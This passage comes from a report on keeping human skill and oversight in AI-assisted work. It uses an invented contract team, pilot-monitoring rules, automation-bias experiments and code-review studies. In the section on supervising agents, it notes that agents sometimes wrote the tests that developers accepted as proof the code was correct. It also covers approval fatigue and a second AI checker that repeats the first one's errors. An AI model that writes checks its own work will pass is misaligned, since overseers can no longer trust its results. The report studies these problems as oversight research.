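The same rule would fail a trainee. With only two unaided contracts a quarter, the trainee would do nearly all their work with AI while they should be learning. Working alone on those two contracts, they might not notice their mistakes and so learn nothing from them. Some learners also do little when they get only general encouragement. In an experiment by Alsaiari and colleagues, also in Fan's review, 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback over a semester. The odds that a student revised their work were about three times as high after specific advice as after prompts to reflect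 on it, and a mixture of the two worked best.

Psychologists have found that people often remember more when practice makes them recall things and correct their own errors, even though it feels harder. Trainees miss that benefit if an assistant removes all the difficulty or if they get completely stuck, so they need to try first and then get help.

AI can provide that help. Kumar and colleagues had 968 people practise showing empathy in conversation while an AI assessed and guided them, and their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations. A total ban on AI in training would rule this out. The Norwegian doctors, Pedersen and colleagues, recommend the detection software mainly for trainees and early-career doctors because it helps them find more polyps. Their recommendation seems to contradict the advice to let learners struggle because it puts the patient first, who benefits whether or not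 the doctor learns anything. Contract reviewers can avoid this conflict more easily. A trainee can read a contract without AI and then run the assistant on it, whereas few patients would agree to a second colonoscopy to help train a doctor.

A person's experience is also specific to a kind of work. Fan describes people as using a skill they have or still forming it, separately for each subject. In the invented team, a senior reviewer who has handled hundreds of supply contracts is a novice with the laboratory lease. The practice rule should therefore depend on the type of contract as well as on who is reading it.

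### Setting aside time without AI

Several writers have proposed that employers protect time for unaided work or study. Goedecke speculates that software engineers may one day need to spend 20 per cent of their time studying their own code by hand, much as doctors attend courses. Anthropic advises managers to consider deliberate ways to keep engineers learning as they work. In medicine, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for using AI safely that covers both the software's benefits and the problem of doctors who resist it. None of these is a measured trial of AI-free time.

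*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) estimates the benefit of working without AI with a simulation. In its equations, a person's skill grows with the tasks they do themselves and shrinks with the tasks they delegate. Simulated workers required to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI kept 92 per cent more capability than those in a baseline where AI failed 5 per cent of the time. Because the equations assume that practice preserves skill, the simulation cannot be evidence that it does. The researchers based the rate at which doctors forget on the single Polish result, and treated all of the fall in that result as lost skill.

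The last period of the Norwegian trial is the closest thing to a measured stretch of work without AI. The doctors may have lost no skill, or lost a little and regained it within a few weeks. The reported result is an average for the whole period, which could hide a short dip.

Gan and Gan suggest that simulations or designed exercises might replace ordinary work done without AI. They cite research in medical education in which simulator training with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Exercises may leave out the unusual cases that come up in a normal week, so an employer would have to check that they cover the job.

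People may also ignore a rule against using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 per cent did so despite stricter warnings. The researchers had to switch to a recruitment platform where they could record screens, which solved the problem. Colleagues with a reputation to protect may behave better than strangers working for a fee, but colleagues also have deadlines, and the strangers' fee did not depend on meeting one.

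### Two practice rules for the contract team

The invented team could write one rule for reviewers who know a type of contract and another for those learning it. The numbers, like the minimum of two contracts a quarter reviewed without AI, are starting points.

A senior reviewer would keep that floor and still list the risks before seeing any flags. The rule might add:

- A colleague picks one of the two contracts, so that you don't always choose the easy ones.
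- Write down your recommendation as well as the risks before you turn the assistant on, then record what you missed and what the assistant missed.
- If the type of contract is new to you, follow the trainee's rule until a colleague who knows it agrees that you can stop.

For a trainee, the whole rule might read:

- Read every contract of the type you are learning with the assistant off, and list the risks, with the clause that creates each one.
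- Show the list to a senior reviewer, who tells you by the next day which risks you missed and where they were.
- After that, you may ask the assistant to explain a clause or criticise your list. Draft your own replacement wording before you look at the assistant's.
- Six weeks after you start, review five old contracts without AI. When you find the risks that matter, you move to the senior rule for that type of contract. You take a similar test six months later.

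The old contracts should include the supplier's contract with the hidden liability limit, because a trainee who has learned to follow the flags will probably miss the limit too. The first test comes several weeks after the lesson because a same-day test would reward short-term memory. Trainees take a second test because passing once does not maintain a skill.

The company should use technical controls for all of this instead of relying on promises. For example, an administrator can switch off the AI's flagging for a contract until the reviewer has submitted the list of risks, which is easier to enforce than an instruction not to look.

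The trainee's rule takes much more time than the senior's. If each of the four newer reviewers needs an hour of feedback a week, each of the eight seniors gives up half an hour, and the trainees' own contracts take longer as well. A manager could be tempted to let trainees review with the assistant from the first day because their contracts would look better, as the practice sheets did in the Turkish school.

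The trainee's rule will also be easier for the team to evaluate than the seniors' rule. A trainee who can't find a hidden liability limit in March but can in June has learned something. The eight seniors together would produce only 16 unaided reviews a quarter, and the Polish researchers needed more than 1,400 examinations to detect a six-point fall. The seniors' skills could decline slowly for years before the team could see it in its own records.

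## Calculating how much unaided skill to keep

The contract team's minimum of two unaided contracts a quarter was a guess. In Gan and Gan's method, the employer decides what share of a given type of error its staff must catch without the AI, tests what share they catch now, and works out how much practice would close the gap. A minimum calculated this way could meet the FAA's objection to quotas that lack validated evidence, provided the employer can measure the inputs.

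### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

The hit rate is the share of faulty contracts in which a reviewer finds the fault. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound contracts in which the reviewer reports a fault that isn't there. An employer needs both, because a reviewer who rejects every contract has a hit rate of 100 per cent. The sensitivity index, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", combines them:

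d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. A rate of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1, and 16 per cent about −1. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of faults and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of sound contracts has a d′ of 0.84 − (−1.28), or 2.12. A reviewer who reports a fault in 80 per cent of contracts, whether they are faulty or sound, has a d′ of zero.

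The index d′ measures skill separately from caution. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.12 who becomes more suspicious and accepts a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent will catch 90 per cent of faults without getting any better at reading contracts.

A company can't look these rates up for legal work. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) examines the New York courts' rules on AI and the research behind them. Existing studies measure how often particular legal tools fail, but not how likely a reviewer is to catch the failure.

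### From a target to a number of contracts

If the invented company wants its reviewers to catch 80 per cent of serious errors without the assistant, with no more than 10 per cent false alarms, they need a d′ of 2.12. Gan and Gan use the square of d′, here about 4.5, because in their model the squares from independent sources of evidence can be added together.

Some of that takes no special training. If employees from other departments catch 20 per cent of the errors at the same false-alarm rate, their d′ is 0.44 and its square is 0.2. The reviewers' trained skill, which Gan and Gan call capability, must supply the remaining 4.3.

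Staff need to exceed the target when the assistant fails if their skill keeps fading before retraining takes effect. In Gan and Gan's example, the required capability is 1, staff lose 10 per cent of their capability each period, and new training first helps after four periods. Staff who start at 1 fall to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 over the next three periods, before any help arrives. To still be at 1 in the last of these periods, they must start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

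If the contract team loses skill at the same rate each month, it needs a starting capability of 4.3 × 1.372, or 5.9. Its reviewers would have to catch 88 per cent of errors on the first day to still catch 80 per cent in the fourth month. If they started at 80 per cent, they would catch only 71 per cent by then.

This probably overstates the team's problem, because reviewers without an assistant get practice from every contract they read. Gan and Gan accept that the reserve can be smaller in that case, or if training already under way will produce qualified people in time. Resignations might hurt the team more than forgetting, since a senior reviewer who leaves takes all of their capability at once.

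The last step is to calculate the quota. A reviewer who must stay at 5.9 and loses 10 per cent a month has to regain about 0.59 a month. Suppose the company's tests show that one unaided contract, with feedback, adds 0.2. The reviewer then needs three a month, or nine a quarter instead of two. If each contract adds 0.4, about half as many are enough. Both gains are made-up examples, and the company would have to measure the real one.

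### Testing with planted errors

Natural errors are often too rare to use in a test. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided without a defence from the debtor. Four per cent contained defects that should have prevented the judgment altogether. At that rate, a tester would have to search about 2,500 files to find 100 with defects that serious.

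Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in documents that someone has already verified, as software testers plant faults in code. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, did this on a large scale to test AI models, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts. Their five kinds of error would suit the contract team:

- ambiguity, such as a deadline that two people could read differently;
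- omission, such as a missing waiver of indirect losses;
- misaligned terms, such as "Services" defined one way and used another;
- structural flaws, such as a reference to a clause that no longer exists;
- inconsistencies, such as a liability cap of £2 million in one place and £1 million in another.

Omissions need particular attention. Roy Choudhury and colleagues cite an American case in which a missing waiver led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the fee. Williams points out that a reviewer who checks only what an AI has written cannot see what it left out and has to redo the work to find it. In the invented example, the assistant made this kind of omission when it failed to flag the supplier's hidden liability limit.

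Planted errors measure only how well people find the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Roy Choudhury's team had AI models write the errors. A legal expert confirmed that the categories were realistic, but specialists in language processing checked the sample of finished errors. The company should have a lawyer write the errors for its own test.

The supposedly sound contracts need checking too, or a reviewer who finds a real fault in one will be marked down for a false alarm. Worledge and colleagues had three law students assess each court file independently and took the majority view. Each assessment took about 14 minutes, and on some requirements the students agreed only moderately. Checking 200 contracts this way would take about 140 hours before the test began. The eight seniors would then need about six hours each to take the test, with the contracts divided among them.

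Even then the result would be rough. If a team's measured hit rate were 80 per cent on 100 faulty and 100 sound contracts, its true rate, at the same level of false alarms, could be anywhere from about 66 to 90 per cent. Measuring how fast skill fades is harder still. Gan and Gan recommend longer intervals between tests, more cases or pooled results, though pooling can hide one weak reviewer.

Williams argues that legal institutions leave the job of evaluating AI to the people least able to do it. A team of twelve has much the same problem. Several companies could share the cost of a set of test contracts, as long as nobody taking the test had seen them before.

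The same contracts can also show how well people use the assistant. Worledge and colleagues compared 66 law students with and without an AI tool. Those with the tool were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster. The experiment did not test how months of using the tool would affect their unaided work.

Gan and Gan would add a third test, which measures the AI alone. Suppose the contract reviewers' squared d′ is 4.5 and the assistant's is 4.0. If their evidence is independent and the reviewers make full use of the assistant's, together they should reach 8.5 and catch 95 per cent of errors. If they catch only 88 per cent, the reviewers may be noticing the same things as the assistant or deferring to it when it is wrong. A plain flag also carries less information than a graded score, which would explain part of the gap. Repeating the assistant's test on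 recent contracts would show whether an update had made it worse.

### Why a better checker can leave weaker staff

Gan and Gan also use their detection model to simulate organisations with automatic checkers of different quality. Each organisation weighs the cost of practice and training against the expected harm from missed errors, taking into account that skill fades. The table shows the simulated results after the checker has been in use for a long time, with 5 per cent false alarms throughout.

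| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

When the best checker is working, extra human skill prevents very few more errors, so the organisation stops paying for routine practice. Its staff then do little better than untrained people, who would catch 12.6 per cent of errors. Most of the gap closes within ten periods because retraining starts at once and takes effect in the next period.

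The organisation in the last row has the lowest expected costs of the three, and over a long run of working and failed periods it misses 8.8 per cent of errors, against 15.0 per cent with the worst checker. During failures, though, it misses 41.3 per cent, against 23.0 per cent with the worst checker. An employer who cares particularly about those periods can set a minimum for unaided skill instead of minimising average cost. A rule that staff must always be able to catch 50 per cent of errors without the checker adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers, and about 15 per cent with the best one. The employer can set such a rule without estimating how often failures happen.

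Gan and Gan's result depends on human skill being useful both when the checker works and when it fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) describes a firm that maintains its workers' skill partly as a reserve for AI failures. Gan and Gan note that if skill mattered only during failures, improving the checker's performance when it works would not by itself reduce the value of skill. Their result can also fail when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms and the checker is weak, because human and machine evidence may then reinforce each other.

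Gan and Gan chose the simulation's inputs for illustration and did not estimate them. They assumed that skill fades by 15 per cent a period and that the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. Few companies would keep a contract assistant that failed so often, although unfamiliar work such as the laboratory lease would also count as a failure if the assistant could not handle it. If failures were rarer, an organisation that minimised average cost would have even less reason to keep its staff in practice. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the 21.5 per cent figure is not a prediction for a real team.

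### Other models, other quotas

Park and colleagues, whose simulation of compulsory practice supplied the 92 per cent figure for working a fifth of the time without AI, use a different equation:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In the first equation, H is a person's capability on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks they delegate. People learn at rate α, but only on tasks they do themselves. They also forget at rate β, and forgetting increases with delegation. The small number ε lets someone who has lost all capability relearn very slowly. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when their colleagues delegate.

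With an AI rated 0.9 on the same scale, capability settles as follows:

| Work done without AI under the rule | Final capability |
|---|---|
| None required | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The 92 per cent is the increase from 0.159 to 0.305. The simulated workers start at about 0.8, so under the 20 per cent rule they still lose more than 60 per cent of their capability. Only the 40 per cent rule leaves them above 0.5, which Park and colleagues treat as the threshold for resilience. An employer who read only the headline figure could adopt the 20 per cent rule without realising that it leaves workers below that threshold.

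The figures also rest on weak evidence. Park and colleagues estimated each field's forgetting rate from a single measured decline, and any equation of this kind can be made to fit one decline. For example, they treated a finding that 38 per cent of pilots failed certain tasks as a 38 per cent loss of skill over 240 months, assuming that nearly all the pilots would once have passed.

The practice simulation uses none of these estimates. Its forgetting rate is 0.03 and its learning rate is 0.05, while the estimates for separate fields were made with the learning rate fixed at 1. Its time steps don't correspond to weeks or months, so an employer cannot tell how soon the predicted loss would arrive. Park and colleagues did fit the equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a proxy for delegation, but they acknowledge that the fit cannot establish causation.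 They also call the model's sharp threshold, beyond which capability collapses, a hypothesis.

A formula in *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) gives a much higher number. It calculates the share of cases people must work through, instead of merely approving, to keep their skill constant. The share is γ/(φπ + γ), where π is how often the AI fails, φ is how much people learn from a failure and γ is how fast they forget. For legal research, Bauer's values are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.35, which give 76 per cent. The share rises as the AI improves, because in this model people learn only from its failures. People could also learn from feedback on planted errors. If half of the cases contained an error, real or planted, the formula would give 61 per cent. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, describes the values as orders of magnitude, not estimates.

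In the worked example, a reviewer on the invented team who handles 500 contracts a quarter would need to review nine of them unaided. The same reviewer would need to review 100 under Park and colleagues' 20 per cent rule, 200 under their 40 per cent rule, and about 380 under Bauer's formula. The results differ because the calculations rest on different assumptions about learning and forgetting. Gan and Gan's method is more useful to an employer because it includes a way to test those assumptions on the employer's own staff.

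These numbers don't determine who should get the practice. Singh and colleagues find that a firm whose workers cannot easily leave gains most by investing in the least skilled, who have the most to learn. If workers can move to another employer, the firm may invest in its most skilled people instead, because the chance to build skill helps to attract them. In the contract team, that could leave the four newer reviewers with the least practice. Singh and colleagues also list rules that employers can apply to newcomers, such as requiring them to complete a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it. The oil company Shell requires early-career staff to frame a problem before they use AI.

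### Alternatives to a human fallback

A company can keep less unaided skill if something else can protect it while the AI is unavailable. Gan and Gan describe four other responses: delaying the decision, suspending the service, using a second check, or accepting more false alarms. Outside experts can also help if they are available before the next important decision.

Delay suits the contract team because many contracts can wait a week. Suspension would mean refusing new supply contracts above a certain value until the assistant was available again. The company could lose a deal either way, so it should decide in advance who may make an exception.

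A company can calculate how much a second check reduces the skill its reviewers need. Suppose an ordinary keyword search for words such as "liable" and "cap" catches half of the errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. Its squared d′ is 1.6, which would reduce the trained skill the reviewers need from 4.3 to 2.7. This subtraction is valid only if the search and the reviewers make different mistakes.

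Accepting more false alarms is the quickest change. In Gan and Gan's simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 per cent lets the organisation with the best checker catch 50.6 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, up from 21.5 per cent. If the contract team let its false alarms rise from 10 to 20 per cent, it could still catch 80 per cent of errors with a capability of 2.6 instead of 4.3. But colleagues would have to recheck 20 of every 100 sound contracts instead of 10, while everyone is already working without the assistant.

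These measures help least when someone must sign a valuable contract tomorrow. The company could apply the 80 per cent target only to urgent, high-value contracts and plan to hold the rest. Fewer reviewers would then need to stay at the higher level, and they could do most of the unaided practice, but the company would need at least one of them on duty at all times.

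## Who monitors, and what monitoring requires

Reviewers who could catch an AI's error will still miss it if nobody is looking, or if two people each assume the other is. Airlines guard against this by making monitoring a job with written duties, including taking the controls from a colleague when necessary. Office AI policies usually just require a person to review the output. In experiments, neither telling people to check a faulty machine nor giving them a partner did much to stop them from following it. In software companies, AI has also produced work faster than reviewers can read it.

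### The pilot monitoring

Airlines used to call the second pilot the "pilot not flying". In 2003 the FAA began to favour "pilot monitoring", to describe pilots by what they were doing. The FAA's 2016 *ACT ARC Recommendation 16-4* explains that monitoring failures kept turning up in accidents. Its later examples include Air France Flight 447 and Asiana Flight 214. The recommendation quotes industry guidance that just urging pilots to pay more attention "will not work", and asks airlines to train them in specific monitoring skills.

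US regulations require airlines to define monitoring duties, and chapter 5 of the FAA's flightpath circular describes them. At any moment, one pilot is the "pilot flying" and the other is the "pilot monitoring". The pilot flying manages the aircraft's path and energy, and both pilots monitor them. Even when the autopilot is on, the pilot flying stays engaged in flying and avoids distractions. If the pilot flying has to do something distracting, they first hand over the aircraft and become the pilot monitoring.

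Pilots hand over roles aloud. One assigns the role, the other accepts it, and they briefly review the state of the aircraft. Otherwise, each pilot might think the other is flying. A pilot returning from a break also gets a briefing, because the aircraft's altitude, route or mode may have changed.

Monitoring means comparing what the aircraft is doing with what it should be doing, so the monitor needs an expectation before looking at the instruments. The FAA advises pilots to fly the aircraft mentally even when the autopilot or the other pilot is flying it. A difference between the expected and actual paths should trigger a correction. Someone who opens an AI's draft with no idea what it should contain has nothing to compare it with and can only judge whether it reads well.

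Airlines also have to keep other work away from the monitoring pilot. That work can come from their own procedures, such as a passenger announcement at 10,000 feet that one airline dropped, so the FAA asks airlines to review existing procedures for any that interfere with monitoring.

### Two challenges, then control

A monitor who sees a problem must act on it, and the FAA recommends doing so in steps. The monitor first states the deviation, then suggests a correction, and finally takes the controls if the pilot flying doesn't act in time. In the FAA's example, the monitor calls "One dot high", meaning the aircraft is slightly above its descent path, and the pilot flying answers "correcting" and returns to the path. If the pilot flying does not respond to two successive challenges, the monitor announces "I have control, going around", abandons the landing and becomes the pilot flying.

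Under the two-challenge rule, silence is a warning, because a pilot can become incapacitated while still sitting upright, and a missing reply may be the only sign. The rule also establishes in advance when a junior co-pilot may overrule a captain, so the co-pilot doesn't have to decide that when the plane is close to the ground.

Sometimes the right decision is to leave the automation alone, because a monitor who intervened at every surprise would add errors. The FAA describes a pilot who sees the aircraft sinking below its path and losing speed. Before the pilot reacts, warnings sound for wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and the automatic guidance switches to its escape commands. The pilot decides not to interfere.

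### Reasonableness checks

The FAA says a reasonableness check should be easy, reliably reveal gross errors, and come before the information affects the flight path. The circular suggests teaching rules of thumb for this. For example, pilots commonly allow three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet of descent, so an aircraft 30,000 feet above its destination should start down about 90 miles out. If the flight computer shows the descent starting at 40 miles, a pilot has probably entered something wrong.

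The crew's next step depends on how much time they have. At the gate, they can compare several sources. The FAA suggests that a crew close to the start of the descent fall back on a simpler, more conservative choice, so that solving the problem does not distract them from flying.

A check of this kind doesn't catch small errors, such as a descent that began at 85 miles instead of 90. But it takes a few seconds, so pilots can do it on every flight, and they do it with knowledge that did not come from the computer.

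### Experiments with a second person

Experiments on automation bias count separately the problems that people miss and the wrong instructions that they follow.

In one experiment in Skitka's *Automation*, a study for NASA, 80 students did a simple computer task modelled on flying. They had to respond to 100 events while keeping a symbol on a moving target. Half of them had an aid that announced the events. It failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that their instruments were always right.

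Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Over all 100 events, however, they gave more correct responses than students without the aid, about 89 against 84. An employer that measured only average performance would find the aid useful and overlook the harm on the events where it failed.

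Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds. Skitka's figures are correlations, so the feeling may not have caused the errors.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid had missed and to follow the aid when it was wrong. The NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The experiment had 48 pairs and 48 students working alone, and both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

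The researchers also tried to reduce the errors with training and warnings. They told some participants that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and showed half of all participants the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither the training instruction nor the on-screen prompt made a significant difference. Participants who learned about automation bias and its two kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong instructions, against 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events. The usual office rule that a person must review AI output closely resembles the ineffective instruction to verify.

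The crew experiment is limited evidence against having a second pilot. The second student had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch the screen, and had no script for challenging a partner or authority to take over. A parallel study with airline pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, but it didn't compare them with solo pilots. With 48 crews of each kind, the student experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. It shows that adding a person isn't enough, but not how much a trained monitor with defined duties would help.

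The second student's sums may have mattered a good deal. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when other manual tasks compete for their attention. In comments Bhana collected, pilots also described monitoring as hard work in itself. People's attention to a monitoring task starts to fall after about five minutes, and reading and interpreting what an automatic system is doing takes more conscious thought than flying by hand. One pilot wrote that some colleagues at the same airline cross-check very well while others don't do it at all.

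Making people accountable may not make them monitor automation more carefully. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in 1998 in flight scenarios where the automation sometimes failed. Pilots whom the researchers had made accountable for their performance did no better than the others. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so an office cannot assume that putting a reviewer's name on a form will produce the same care. The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming information that had not been there, so asking reviewers afterwards whether they checked something is a poor test of whether they did.

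### Code review at one company

Programmers submit most changes to a shared program as pull requests, which a colleague can read and comment on before the change goes in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached it in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests.

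The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

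The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of human-reviewed pull requests with a written comment fell from about 44 to 31 per cent.

Developers at the company reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before. Soon after submitting AI-written code, they were no more likely to fix bugs than to add features. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that these measures miss slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, and that the company was unusually well placed to use AI. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may also have read it carefully and found nothing wrong.

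AI-written pull requests were as likely as others to get a human review once the researchers allowed for author, month and size, so the thinner review wasn't specific to AI-written work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors caused it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", a term that suggests people running many agents, the review rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so agents cannot explain all of the difference.

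Studies disagree on whether AI-written code takes more rounds of discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but about 20 per cent more time from first human review to completion. Either way, each piece of AI work seems to need at least as much human attention as before, and there are many more pieces.

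### How people supervise agents

People can supervise an agent before and during its work as well as after. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in mid-2025. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result. Few watched it run in real time. They usually gave the agent small, quick tasks and looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run.

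Many of the developers took shortcuts when they reviewed the result. They read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although the agent had sometimes written the tests. They skimmed the output and the agent's summary. They tended to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects, where they were least able to judge its work.

These shortcuts are understandable, because a developer who asks for one correction may have to read everything again in case the agent changed something else. Some developers avoided them. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on him to know how the code worked. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 developers had chosen to use agents heavily, so the interviews can't show how common each habit is elsewhere.

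Agents also interrupt people to ask for permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. This position paper draws on other people's research and users' own accounts, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how often it happens.

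An employer could measure how often people approve requests without reading them by occasionally inserting one that staff should refuse, such as sending a document to a wrong address, with the sending disabled. Approval logs wouldn't be enough, because a user who clicks "yes" within a second may have recognised a harmless command, and one who takes a minute may have been away from the screen. The employer should tell staff that it runs these tests, and use the results to change the number and form of approval requests before it blames anyone.

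Mitchell and colleagues propose that employers rotate people out of supervision, train them to recognise fatigue, and preserve their skill in the underlying work. They also propose that agent makers add deliberate pauses at important points. These proposals fit the cockpit evidence on attention, but the paper includes no experiment comparing offices that use them with offices that don't.

### Two pilots, one aircraft

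An airliner has two trained people for one flight path. If one employee supervises ten agents, each agent gets a twentieth of that attention, or six minutes an hour, minus the time needed to recall what it was doing. The employee also fills both cockpit roles, because the person who asked for the work and wants it finished is the one who checks it.

Speed matters as much as the ratio. When an aircraft drifts above its descent path, the monitor usually has time to speak, wait for a reply and speak again. An agent can send an e-mail in a second, too fast for anyone to challenge it, so the pause has to come before the action. In the contract team's table, for example, the agent needs approval to send anything.

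Too many pauses for approval tire reviewers, so an office must choose them carefully. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for designing software around agents, recommends review at predefined actions and when something unusual happens, while routine work continues within declared limits. Suppose the invented company's agent asked permission to open a contract, attach it, address the e-mail, send it and file it. A reviewer with eight contracts a day would answer 40 requests. If the agent asked only once per contract, just before sending, the reviewer would answer eight and could reasonably read them all. For the review to be useful, each request has to show the recipient, the attached file and any difference from the approved text.

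### A reviewer who did not write the prompt

An office could copy the two cockpit roles by naming a reviewer who did not write the prompt. The prompt's author may read the answer as if it matched the request, and an independent reader is more likely to notice what it actually says. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research in which people involved with AI-written pull requests were often steering the agent instead of reviewing the code independently.

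The separate reviewer starts with less knowledge, though. Several developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found code harder to check because they had not written it, and one described his understanding as "very surface level". A reviewer who wrote neither the text nor the prompt knows even less. Airlines address this with a briefing at handover. In an office, the briefing should cover the purpose of the work, the terms that someone has already approved and which version is current.

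The briefing should leave out what the AI concluded. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A reviewer who receives the assistant's list of flags with the contract would probably check only the flags, as the reviewer did in the invented supplier's case.

Having two people read every contract would double the reading. The hypothetical team has twelve people who each handle about 500 contracts a quarter, or 6,000 in all. If the eight seniors gave one contract in ten a second reading, they would do 600 a quarter, or 75 each, which is a little more than one per working day. That is manageable if the team picks the most valuable and unfamiliar contracts. The four newer reviewers should not be sole checkers until they can find the errors unaided, just as both pilots in a cockpit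 must be able to fly the aircraft.

### A limit on work per reviewer

The developers' experience supports limiting how much one person reviews, because the company that He and colleagues studied set a target for output but none for review. They advise employers to set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which work can go without human review, and track which work nobody reads any more. They do not give a maximum number of reviews per person, so a limit of ten or fifty would have no more evidence behind it than the contract team's first guess about unaided practice.

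The team could work out its own limit by planting errors in contracts at different times of day. Suppose, to invent a result, that reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors in their first six contracts of the day and 60 per cent after that. With a limit of six a day, each reviewer would read 378 contracts over a quarter of about 63 working days, and the team of 12 would read 4,536. That would leave 1,464 of its 6,000 contracts unread, or 2,064 if the team also gave 600 a second reading. Reading all 6,000 and giving 600 a second reading would take 18 people.

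Few managers would agree to hire six more reviewers after buying an assistant to save time. But the calculation still forces the company to decide which contracts need a full reading, a decision it would otherwise leave to tired reviewers. It could exempt some contracts from the rule that one person reads all of the text, such as short confidentiality agreements on the company's own unchanged template. If it exempts nothing and hires nobody, reviewers will skim, and the record will show that they approved everything.

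A limit on the number of contracts is also easy to evade. A manager could count a 90-page lease and a two-page renewal as one contract each, and reviewers could finish six by reading faster. The team would do better to limit pages or hours of reading and to check the error rate from time to time. Airlines do not need such a limit because a crew cannot fly two aircraft at once.

### A second AI as checker

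A second AI can read every contract, never tires and costs little, so companies will use one. At He and colleagues' company, a second AI became the most common reviewer. It could help a good deal with errors that people tend to miss late in the day, such as a reference to a clause that no longer exists.

However, AI review also creates work. In a survey, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 89 per cent of developers check whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. Its results do not support the idea that AI review removes the problem of having too much to review. The survey can't show that AI review fails to help, because people with too many pull requests may be more likely to adopt it.

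The larger risk is that both AIs make the same mistake. Suppose the invented company's assistant misses 10 of every 100 risky clauses, and a second AI has the same miss rate. If their errors were unrelated, the second would catch about nine of the ten that the first missed. If both read the same faulty scan, or were trained on similar contracts, the second might miss six of the ten, and those six would pass both checks.

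Agreement between agents can also make people less careful. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave the same prompt to two agents and was more confident when their answers matched. That is reasonable only to the extent that the agents tend to fail on different things.

The contract team could make shared errors less likely by choosing a second AI from a different supplier, giving it the original file instead of the text the assistant extracted, and asking it a different question. For example, the second AI could list every place where the contract limits what someone has to pay, without seeing the assistant's flags. These steps don't guarantee that the two AIs will make independent errors. To measure this, the team can run both on the contracts with planted errors and count the errors both miss, which their separate scores would not show.

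A second AI also can't replace the pilot monitoring, who can both refuse to continue and take over the work. The AI can block an e-mail if the company gives it that power, but nobody can ask it to finish negotiating a contract.

### The contract team's monitoring duty

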